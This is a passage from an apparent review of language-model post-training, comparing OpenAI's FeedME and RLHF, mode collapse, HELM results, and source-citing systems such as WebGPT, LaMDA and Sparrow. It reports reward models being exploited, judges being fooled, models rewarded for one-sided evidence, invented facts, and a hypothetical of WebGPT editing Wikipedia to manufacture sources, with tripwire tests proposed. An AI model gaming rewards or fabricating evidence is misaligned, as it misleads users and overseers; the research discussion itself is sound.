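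This changes the weakness that the KL penalty was meant to contain, but does not remove it. A rubric makes the criteria explicit, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the method depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, warns that a judge that is itself a model can be "flattered, padded, and fooled".

Some developers still use RLHF in the strict sense. The open recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage of reinforcement learning against a reward model, but its developers used an existing reward model and collected no new human labels. They also ran into an alignment tax. When they trained on all the prompts in a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, without filtering, their model became noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding.

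*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found major developers virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's labelers had only 19 respondents, but outsiders have even less information about the people whose judgements were used to train most later models.

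## Which training method OpenAI's customers were using

When OpenAI made InstructGPT the API's default in January 2022, it named RLHF as the core technique. But OpenAI wrote in a footnote that the versions in the API used a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe in a later publication. That method was FeedME, which involves no reinforcement learning. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, API customers had no model trained with the full RLHF method until text-davinci-003.

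### The models in the API

OpenAI explained its methods more fully in "Model index for researchers", a web page it published late in 2022 and later removed. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the index when they compared six OpenAI models in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, and they repeated its main entries. They write that FeedME is short for "Feedback Made Easy".

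| Model | In service | Starting model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instruction model (davinci-instruct-beta) | January 2021 | GPT-3 | SFT on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | By January 2022 | davinci, the largest GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | By June 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF |

During an outage on 24 June 2022, OpenAI (2022) advised customers whose fine-tuned models had stopped working to use text-davinci-002 instead, so that model was part of the regular service by then.

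text-davinci-002 was more than a retrained text-davinci-001. OpenAI built it on code-davinci-002, a newer model whose training data included billions of lines of public source code, and which became the base of the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI had not used the name GPT-3.5 in public before the index appeared, so customers couldn't easily tell that they were no longer using a version of GPT-3. If text-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-001, the new base model may well be the reason, since the post-training method was the same.

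The index also omitted the training method for text-ada-001, the smallest of the instruction models, as a commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* noticed.

### How FeedME works

FeedME starts with human demonstrations, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning does. Existing OpenAI models then write more answers, and labelers rate the overall quality of each one from 1 to 7. OpenAI keeps only the answers rated 7. The new model learns to imitate both these answers and the human demonstrations.

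Leaving out RLHF's KL penalty and pretraining mix, the two methods maximise these quantities:

$$\text{FeedME:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\phi(y_i\mid x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF:}\quad E_{y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

In the FeedME formula, each *y_i* is one of *N* approved answers that OpenAI chose before training began, and the model learns to give those answers a high probability π. In the RLHF formula, *y* is an answer the model has just written, and *r* is the reward model's score for it. The answers the model learns from therefore change as the model changes.

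Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Labelers would rate A a 7, B a 6 and C a 2. FeedME's training set contains only A, so training makes A more likely at the expense of both B and C, even though B is nearly as good. In RLHF, the reward model might score the three answers 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0. The average score, weighted by the model's current probabilities, is 0.54, so a training step makes A and B more likely because they score above the average, and makes C less likely.

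FeedME therefore gives the model no direct information about its own bad answers. But a person has approved every answer the model imitates, so there is no reward model whose errors it could learn to exploit.

The two methods may have been less separate in practice. In the discussion under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Jan Leike was asked which models had written the rated answers. He replied that they came from "A mix of previously trained models", with very few samples from base models, if any. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, FeedME would have passed on part of what they had learned. But Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained them, and they could equally have been supervised models or earlier FeedME models.

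Another commenter argued that a difference would remain even then. In RLHF, a habit that scores well appears more often in the model's next answers, where it can be rewarded again and grow stronger. FeedME can only train the model to copy habits already in its training set.

### How text-davinci-002 did on an independent benchmark

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, November 2022), known as HELM, is the best outside evidence about text-davinci-002. Stanford researchers ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tests, usually with five worked examples in the prompt. They knew little about how OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 and listed its size as unknown.

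It was the most accurate model in the study and won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons with the others. It also did best when the researchers added typos to the questions or changed their dialect. On TruthfulQA it answered 62.0% of questions correctly, far ahead of the runner-up, a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, at 36.2%. (The InstructGPT paper's TruthfulQA figures come from a different test format and aren't comparable.)

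Liang and colleagues saw the strong results of the OpenAI and Anthropic models as a sign that instruction training has broad benefits. For text-davinci-002, those benefits are hard to separate from those of a newer base model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, code-davinci-002 got 52.1% right without instruction training, compared with 35.0% for text-davinci-002. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in language tasks, where text-davinci-002 beat code-davinci-002 on two types of task but was otherwise about as good or worse. They attribute this to an alignment tax, but they tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 examples per dataset, so small differences mean little.

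HELM tested for bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. A passage might mention an old man and a young man and ask which one is forgetful. In half of the questions the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". text-davinci-002 was correct 89.5% of the time, and no other model reached 50%. But when the passage didn't contain the answer, its mistakes tended to follow common stereotypes. The same was true of the next two most accurate models and of no others. Because text-davinci-002 made few mistakes, this is a smaller problem than it would be in a less accurate model.

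The toxicity results provide little evidence about FeedME. In ordinary tasks such as answering questions and summarising, nearly all the models, including those with no safety training, produced very little toxic text. All the models produced more when the prompt was toxic.

HELM's method of counting toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts was also flawed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) points out that HELM drew five continuations for each prompt instead of the usual 25, counted identical toxic continuations only once, and still divided by five. A model that wrote the same toxic sentence five times would get a toxicity rate of 20% instead of 100%, so repetitive models could look safer than they are.

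Liang and colleagues also tested how well the models could write disinformation. They asked for headlines supporting a given claim about COVID-19 or climate change, and crowdworkers rated how well each headline supported it. text-davinci-002 scored highest, at 4.22 out of 5 compared with 3.60 for davinci, as one would expect of a model trained to follow instructions and not to refuse them. But the researchers also found that OpenAI's instruction models produced less varied text than its base models, which might limit their use for propaganda because repetitive propaganda is easier to detect.

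### How RLHF got the blame for repetitive answers

Customers had noticed the lack of variety too. In *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), OpenAI acknowledged that some of them found InstructGPT's answers "significantly less creative" than those of the base models, something it had not learned from testing the models on public benchmarks.

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post from November 2022, documented the problem in detail. It was written under the name janus by someone then working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. "Mode collapse" originally described a common failure of an older type of image generator, and janus used it to describe a language model's tendency to strongly favour a few particular outputs.

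When janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", it repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there was no one answer to this question. It often gave a single next word or piece of a word a probability above 99%. The base model, davinci, gave varied replies. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42, while text-davinci-002 was strongly biased towards 97. Rewording the prompt changed text-davinci-002's most likely number, often to 33 or 42, and when the prompt described the roll of a fair die, the model was biased towards the highest number.

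Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely to appear, made little difference at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. Editing the answer partway through didn't help much either. In one test, janus inserted a sentence about naive people who mistake shadows for substance, and text-davinci-002 still ended with the same sentence, word for word.

At first, janus suspected that the model had learned a stock reply to controversial questions. That couldn't explain why it also kept ending a comic story about a lawyer hired to represent Google's LaMDA with the narrator walking out. RLHF seemed a better explanation, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the outputs that earn the most reward. The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF".

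Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. In the correction, janus described discussing the theory with dozens of people, none of whom objected, and perhaps mistaking the silence of well-informed people for agreement. The observations still stood, but janus now attributed them to a "mystery method", which the model index later identified as FeedME.

None of this ruled out similar problems with RLHF. janus also described an example from OpenAI's earlier research on summarisation, in which researchers deliberately trained a model too hard against its reward model. The model then wrote every summary to the same template, with misspellings such as "postponees".

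### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

text-davinci-003 made it possible to compare FeedME with RLHF in two models from the same base. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because OpenAI didn't publish the training data for either model.

Scale found that text-davinci-003 was better than text-davinci-002 at following instructions without examples. Its accuracy was more than 30% higher when classifying 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. But with four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was slightly ahead, at 91.6% against 87.2%. text-davinci-003 was also wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Scale supplied OpenAI with human ratings, so it had an interest in showing that RLHF worked, but these results are not especially favorable to RLHF.

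Ye and colleagues got less encouraging results on tests with fixed answers. text-davinci-003 did about as well as its predecessor on most tasks and worse on classifying sentiment and on judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. They concluded that RLHF had made the model's answers more human-like without giving it much new ability. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* likewise called the difference between the two models "modest".

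The evidence on variety is more disputed. In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which repeated some of janus's tests. text-davinci-003 did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the two trained models. The story about the lawyer was a poor example, since the narrator also left in six of ten versions by davinci. However, the researchers used a low temperature, which makes any model more repetitive.

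They suggested that the KL penalty might protect RLHF models, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. But InstructGPT's penalty tied the RLHF model to the supervised model, not the base model, so it would not restore variety that supervised training had already removed.

One reader, who had spent hours trying to write Japanese *waka* verse with both models, replied that the tests must be missing something. The reader found that text-davinci-002 switched easily between subjects and forms, while text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment. The reader also found that text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT kept writing rhyming poems when told not to. Scale had praised text-davinci-003 for rhyming on request, which text-davinci-002 mostly failed to do, so the same change may have caused both the improvement and the complaint.

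The reader also questioned the Conjecture researchers' measure, which was how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next word or number. A model could have many possible next words at every point in a story and still end every story with a wedding, as one RLHF model had done. The reader suggested comparing the meanings of whole answers instead. One of the researchers had already tried this with OpenAI's software, but gave up because the software rated similar answers as very different.

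### Why post-training makes answers less varied

Later research suggests that both methods can reduce variety, for different reasons.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself causes mode collapse. Suppose two good answers score 1.00 and 0.99. A model that gives each half the time averages 0.995, while a model that always gives the first averages 1.00. Unless the objective includes some other term, training favors dropping the second answer.

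The KL penalty is such a term, but at the strengths developers use, it may be too weak. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows this for a choice between two answers, A and B, when people disagree about which is better. If a share *p* of them prefers A, the best possible model under RLHF or DPO has these odds of choosing A over B:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

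Here π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. If 60% of people prefer A and the starting model chooses each answer half the time, a β of 0.1 gives A odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model therefore chooses A 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer B. With the β of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the odds are more than 600 million to 1. Real training pushes a model toward this optimum but stops well before reaching it.

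FeedME has no reward model, so this argument doesn't apply to it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is a better guide. It measures variety after each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish their training data and intermediate versions. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used software to compare the answers' meanings. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

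| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before any preference training or reinforcement learning began. Its supervised data was about 2.3 million answers written by two other models. Instruct, whose data came from a wider range of sources, lost less at that stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matters as well as the method. The comparison isn't perfect, because Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, so RL-Zero's good result doesn't show that learning from human preferences would preserve variety.

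Like Think's supervised stage, FeedME trains a model to imitate answers written by other models. OpenAI narrowed the selection further by keeping only answers rated 7. It is therefore plausible that imitation made text-davinci-002 repetitive without any RLHF, but outsiders can't confirm this without OpenAI's data.

The Olmo results also support the poetry reader's objection. In creative writing, the Think model's range of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the researchers' scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was telling much the same story in more varied words, so measuring word choice alone would show an improvement.

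Some loss of variety is desirable, because a model that stops giving wrong answers will also give fewer different ones. When the researchers compared correct answers alone, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Although the trained models' stories were very alike, an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

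### Whether OpenAI misled its readers

In February 2025, LessWrong users argued about whether OpenAI had lied about its training methods. The case against the company relies on its own statements. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reported how much people preferred the resulting models, and wrote that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on its API. In August 2022, it called RLHF "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today". At the time, its deployed models included text-davinci-002, which it had trained with FeedME rather than RLHF.

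OpenAI's defenders replied that the company had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the InstructGPT paper, and that the January footnote had disclosed a difference. They accepted that most people would assume the models were the same and that the company had done little to correct this assumption, although individual researchers had corrected it. A critic then challenged them to find anyone who had understood the situation correctly between the January announcement and when the model index appeared, which the critic dated to October 2022.

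The footnote is evidence against outright lying, but it was a poor disclosure, because few readers would guess that a method "slightly different" from reinforcement learning contained no reinforcement learning. The August statement is harder to defend. It might be loosely true if RLHF models had written many of the answers that FeedME imitated, or if OpenAI was using "RL from human feedback" for any training that involves human ratings. OpenAI gave no hint of either meaning, and in the same document it said it wanted to be transparent about how well its alignment techniques worked in practice.

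The confusion affects how far InstructGPT's record with customers can count as evidence for ChatGPT's methods, because for ten months those customers were using models trained with FeedME. There is no public evidence that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

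## Answers tied to sources: WebGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow

A labeler comparing two answers can usually tell which is clearer, but often can't tell which is true without looking things up. OpenAI's WebGPT, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow all search for information and can show where it came from, which makes their answers easier to check. The evidence for all three comes from paid raters and the researchers themselves.

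### True, honest, grounded and supported

An answer is *true* if it matches the facts and *honest* if the speaker believes it. TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, uses the literal sense of "true", so a slogan or a line from a novel doesn't count. None of the three projects measured honesty, and Glaese and colleagues think training for it will require methods that examine the inside of a model.

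An answer is *grounded*, in Google's sense, if an authoritative outside source supports what it claims about the world. The source has to exist, but the model doesn't have to show it. DeepMind's standard, *supported and plausible*, depends on the evidence the rater can see. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* to test GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter question-answering model that preceded Sparrow. GopherCite gives a quotation with each answer, usually from a web page. Raters call the answer plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the quotation is enough to convince them that the whole answer is true.

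An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. To a TruthfulQA question about what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's advertising slogan. Raters marked the answer as both supported and plausible. GopherCite also wrote that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

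On TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible but only 22% truthful and informative. Gopher, its base model, scored 21% on the second measure without citing anything. Part of the problem is that few web pages explain that Red Bull can't make you grow wings, so it is easier to find a quotation for the false answer than for the true one. GopherCite did better when someone had debunked the myth. For example, it correctly answered that people use all of their brain, and quoted an article about the belief that they use only 10%.

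Some true answers are also impossible to support this way. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was an AI researcher. No short quotation can prove this, because the proof would be a list of every president's occupations.

### How WebGPT searched the web

WebGPT is GPT-3 with access to Microsoft's Bing search engine. Software converts each web page to plain text and shows the model the question, the current section of the page and a summary of the model's past actions. The model writes one command, and the software carries it out and shows the model the updated text. The summary is the model's only memory of earlier steps.

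| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens another page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where a phrase occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage as a reference |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves within a page or returns to the previous one |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops without answering |

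The Quote command works only if the passage is on the page, so WebGPT can't save an invented quotation. In the main tests, browsing stopped after at most 100 actions, and the model then wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages. When asked why society considers some words "bad", it saved five passages from three websites. Its answer cited two of the passages, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page.

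Nakano and colleagues took most of their questions from the Reddit forum ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"). They blocked Reddit so the model couldn't copy the replies. Contractors first answered questions using the same browser, taking about 15 minutes each, and GPT-3 learned to imitate their commands and answers. The contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, taking around 10 minutes per pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. Five of the 56 contractors produced about half of all the data.

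To compare answers, a contractor rated how trustworthy each source was and marked how well the sources backed each claim. Contractors did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. But the reward model learned only from the contractor's overall choice. Adding some of the more detailed ratings did not significantly improve the model's accuracy.

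### Why reranking beat reinforcement learning

The researchers used the reward model to choose the best of 64 answers and, separately, to train the model with reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answers only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than choosing the best of 64 alone.

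One advantage of reranking is simply that it gives the model more attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of producing an excellent answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one from *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a *p* of 20%, the chance of at least one excellent answer is 59% for four attempts and 97% for 16. The reward model still has to score that answer highest, and real attempts are not fully independent. Variety is useful because 64 identical answers would be no better than one. Nakano and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning reduces variety, which may be why it added so little to reranking.

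Extra attempts are especially useful when a model searches the web. A single attempt may follow a poor link and never recover, whereas 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model scores them after the searches are finished. The researchers also suspected that reinforcement learning exploited the reward model's mistakes more than reranking did. Most of the reward model's training examples came from imitation and reranking, so it was trained on fewer answers like those that reinforcement learning produces.

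Menick and colleagues' results for GopherCite agree only in part. These are the percentages of answers that raters found supported and plausible, with margins of error of about 6 to 8 points:

| Questions | Supervised, one answer | RL, one answer | Supervised, reranked | RL, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 50% | 61% | 80% | 75% |
| ELI5 explanations | 36% | 46% | 58% | 67% |

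Reinforcement learning improved GopherCite's answers on both question sets when the model wrote only one answer per question. Combined with reranking, it did slightly worse than reranking alone on factual questions but better on explanations, possibly because its training included more questions that called for them.

### How good WebGPT's answers were

Labelers preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. Both used the same browser. Imitation alone would not normally take a model past 50%, so this is decent evidence that using human comparisons of answers improved the model's results beyond what imitation achieved.

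WebGPT also beat the highest-voted Reddit answers, 69% to 31%, whereas an earlier system had won only 23% of such comparisons. For this test the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and hired new contractors, who received much shorter instructions. Nakano and colleagues still consider the 56% result more meaningful, because contractors found facts hard to check without references and differences in style could reveal which answer came from Reddit. Many ELI5 questions also receive only a few careless replies.

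On TruthfulQA, human graders found 75% of WebGPT's answers true, and 54% both true and informative. WebGPT did better than every version of GPT-3 in the comparison but worse than humans. The largest GPT-3 with a cautious prompt replied "I have no comment" to 49% of questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT sensibly replied that you might cut yourself. But when asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, it relied on a bad source and said that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

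WebGPT improved on its base model here, while GopherCite barely did. Their treatment of sources may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's contractors considered whether a source was trustworthy and accepted common knowledge without a quotation, so WebGPT did not need a web page to answer whether Red Bull gives people wings. GopherCite had to quote from whatever Google returned. The two systems also had different base models and graders, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

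A separate test measured how much searching itself helped. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a version of GPT-3 trained to give short answers was right 59% of the time from memory and 70% when it could read WebGPT's answer first.

Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, but they did not measure this directly because labelers had trouble spotting subtle inventions. WebGPT's remaining errors were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

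### The risk of live web access

WebGPT had live access to the web during training as well as in use. Nakano and colleagues worried that a model able to fill in web forms might learn, for example, to edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. It could learn this without a human demonstration, because if it happened to try such an edit during reinforcement learning and received a high score, training would make it more likely to try again.

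The WebGPT paper judged the actual risk of giving the model web access to be very low. WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and the paper considered it far from capable of escaping these limits. For more capable models, it argued that developers should need stronger proof of safety before allowing web access, even in training. It also suggested tripwire tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave so that developers can catch the problem early. The argument about WebGPT therefore depends on its restricted commands and limited ability, and neither would apply to a later model that can fill in forms or write software.

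### LaMDA's draft, query and rewrite

LaMDA first drafts a reply without tools, then checks it using a search system, a calculator and a translator. Each tool takes a line of text and returns text. To train LaMDA to do this, Google had crowdworkers read conversations and look for claims that needed checking. They wrote search queries, read the results and rewrote the model's statements to match, adding web addresses where necessary. LaMDA learned from about 40,000 conversation turns annotated this way.

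Thoppilan and colleagues show the process in a conversation about Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian sculptor:

1. A user asks what LaMDA thinks of Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft praises them and adds that she was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró.
2. LaMDA sends the query "Miró and Gascoigne" to its tools and receives a snippet from a gallery's website about how Gascoigne came to art late in life.
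3. It repeats the query and receives a second snippet from the same page, which mentions that she practised avant-garde Japanese flower arrangement before becoming a sculptor.
4. LaMDA rewrites its reply. The claim about Miró is gone, and in its place is the fact about flower arrangement, with a link to the page.

The original claim was almost certainly false. Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, and Miró's career, as Thoppilan and colleagues date it, began in 1918 and was over by then. But LaMDA dropped the claim because the search results did not support it, not because they contradicted it, so the same process could also remove a true statement if the search missed the evidence for it.

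The first word LaMDA generates at each step determines whether the text goes to the tools ("TS", for toolset) or to the person ("User"). The software allowed at most four queries in this example, to prevent an endless loop.

In the main test, 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world were grounded. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and the majority decided. Among replies with claims that weren't common knowledge, 65% gave a web address. This share is called citation accuracy, a misleading name because it does not measure whether the page at that address supports the claim.

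Groundedness can also improve without the model becoming more useful. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 replies make claims, and sources support the claims in 45 of those, for a groundedness of 75%. If the model becomes more cautious and makes claims in only 40 replies, all of them supported, its groundedness rises to 100%. Google therefore also reported *informativeness*, the share of all replies that make supported claims, which falls from 45% to 40% in this example.

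LaMDA was more informative than crowdworkers without search tools, but much less informative than those who had them. It also did less well when Google had it play Mount Everest and answer questions about itself. About 30% of those replies contained facts that crowdworkers couldn't trace to a known source. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

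### From GopherCite to Sparrow

GopherCite made checking easier by showing the relevant passage instead of only a web address. As the model wrote a quotation, software restricted it to text that appeared word for word in the source. This guaranteed that the quotation was genuine, but people still had to judge whether it supported the answer.

Menick and colleagues found that the best versions of GopherCite gave supported and plausible answers to 80% of a filtered set of factual questions and 67% of a filtered set of ELI5 questions. Human-written answers to the factual questions, with passages from Wikipedia as evidence, scored 84%. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model gave its answer a low score. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest-scoring answers, its success rate on the rest rose to about 90% for the factual questions and 80% for ELI5.

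Sparrow brought this method into conversation, where some questions call for a search ("What is the radius of Earth?") and others don't ("How are you?"). When Sparrow searches, it writes a query, and software retrieves a passage of up to 500 characters from a page that Google finds. Sparrow writes its reply with this passage in its context, and the rater or user sees the passage beside the reply.

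To teach Sparrow when to search, Glaese and colleagues showed raters four replies at a time, two with evidence and two without. Each choice indicated both which reply was best and whether evidence was useful. The finished system writes eight candidates, four without evidence and four with evidence from two search queries, using two results from each. It shows the candidate with the highest combined score for rater preference and compliance with Sparrow's written rules. Sparrow and its raters agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to show evidence.

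When Sparrow showed evidence, raters found 78% of its factual replies supported and plausible, compared with 61% for a prompted model that always searched. The comparison somewhat favors Sparrow, because it could avoid showing evidence when the search results were poor. The last column below multiplies the first two figures to estimate how often, when raters wanted evidence, each version gave a supported and plausible reply with evidence.

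| Version | Supported and plausible when it showed evidence | Showed evidence when raters wanted it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, always searched | 61% | 100% | 61% |
| Prompted, chose whether to search | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Supervised, best of 8 | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Sparrow (RL, best of 8) | 78% | 84% | 66% |

On this stricter measure, Sparrow's lead over the model that always searches falls from 17 points to about 5, and the supervised model does slightly better than Sparrow. The measure is too harsh, however, because it counts every reply without evidence as a failure, including sometimes when Sparrow was correctly declining a medical question. About half the time, raters also decided after seeing the reply that it didn't need evidence after all. Still, reinforcement learning doesn't seem to explain much of the improvement in evidence,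 since supervised training with reranking did about as well.

DeepMind also compared Sparrow with GopherCite on 121 ELI5 questions, and required Sparrow to search for every one. Raters found 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's supported and plausible, a difference within the margin of error of about 7 points. They preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, although Sparrow was a quarter of GopherCite's size and chose from four candidate answers instead of 16. GopherCite's own paper had reported that 67% of its answers to these questions were supported and plausible, so a difference of several points between two such studies may come only from collecting new ratings.

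A reply rated "supported and plausible" can still be wrong, so some of the researchers did a small check of factual accuracy. They collected 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a prompted model that never searched, and rated the factual claims using outside sources. They judged 63% of Sparrow's replies to be entirely true, compared with 44% of the other model's. They rated around 80% of Sparrow's replies at least "mostly true".

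This is the most direct evidence that Sparrow's methods made its answers more accurate, but it is limited because the researchers were grading their own system and could have told from the quotations which model they were reading. They published the conversations and their ratings for others to check. They also stressed that the raters had not been trying to make Sparrow fail, and that anyone who did try could easily find mistakes.

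### Can citations persuade people of false answers?

Citations make an answer look more reliable even when it is wrong. Nakano and colleagues raised this problem about their own system, WebGPT. It made fewer false statements than GPT-3 but sounded more authoritative, and people already tend to rely too much on automated systems. Training could make this worse, because the reward model learns which references convince labelers and so can reward a one-sided selection of evidence that they find convincing.

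They saw early signs of this when they asked WebGPT leading questions. They took 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote three questions about each: a sceptical one, a neutral one and one that assumed the belief was true, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Questions that assumed the belief seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, although 60 questions are too few to be sure. Sparrow could also accept a false premise. When a user asked whether the Martians who manipulated Barack Obama had used electromagnetic waves or ultrasound, it answered electromagnetic waves and cited an article about sensors for the nervous system.

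The researchers mainly reply that checking whether a source supports a claim is much easier than checking whether the claim is true. Labelers agree more often about whether a passage supports a claim, which gives the model clearer feedback, and users can read the passage and decide for themselves. This is a good reason to show sources to labelers, who are paid to read them, but it is less convincing for ordinary users, who may see that an answer has a citation and not read the source.

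The WebGPT and GopherCite researchers both suggest addressing one-sided evidence through *debate*, in which one model argues for a claim and another looks for evidence against it. Neither team tested this, and Glaese and colleagues describe other researchers' early results as mixed. Menick and colleagues argue that a list of approved websites, though simpler, would not fully solve the problem because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every subject.

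None of the papers tested whether a citation makes people more likely to believe a false answer. The closest evidence is from Sparrow, where participants rated how much they trusted the model after talking to it. They called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the model that never searched. Trust therefore rose about as much as accuracy, which is somewhat reassuring, but these averages don't show whether people trusted the right answers.

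### Invented facts in late 2026

Models still make things up, and how often varies greatly by model and test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics for the firm Artificial Analysis. The test measures how many facts a model can recall and whether it detects gaps in its knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at the launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

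Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 67% recall, the best score Artificial Analysis had recorded by autumn 2026, before it removed questions that had become too easy. The firm also measures a *hallucination rate*, which is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Only one model in the same results had a rate below 12%.

These rates measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest has a hallucination rate of 50%, but only 20% of its replies are wrong. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest rate in the autumn results, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost always declined when it didn't know the answer.

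Questions with a false premise are harder. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming prompts designed to provoke inventions. When the prompt involved a nonexistent package from npm, a large library of JavaScript code, the models made something up 94% of the time, and the largest models 87% of the time. When it involved a nonexistent Java function, the models made something up 33% of the time, and the largest models 15% of the time. Programmers would see far fewer inventions in ordinary work, where most of the packages they ask about exist.

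Access to sources has not solved the problem. Voronoi cites tests by the European Broadcasting Union in which AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated false claims even after the charity had published articles about them. GopherCite had answered the question about the brain correctly because a debunking article was available, but such an article is evidently not always enough.

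These errors also appear in professional work. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 58% to 88% on questions about US federal court cases. Models have improved a great deal since then, but prominent law firms were still submitting court documents with invented material in April 2026.

That same month, the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change. Claude wrote that poetry boosts memory by 27%, as Illingworth (2026) recounts in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. The study did not cover memory, and Illingworth noticed the mistake only because the paper was his own.

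## Screening candidate replies: LaMDA's safety classifier

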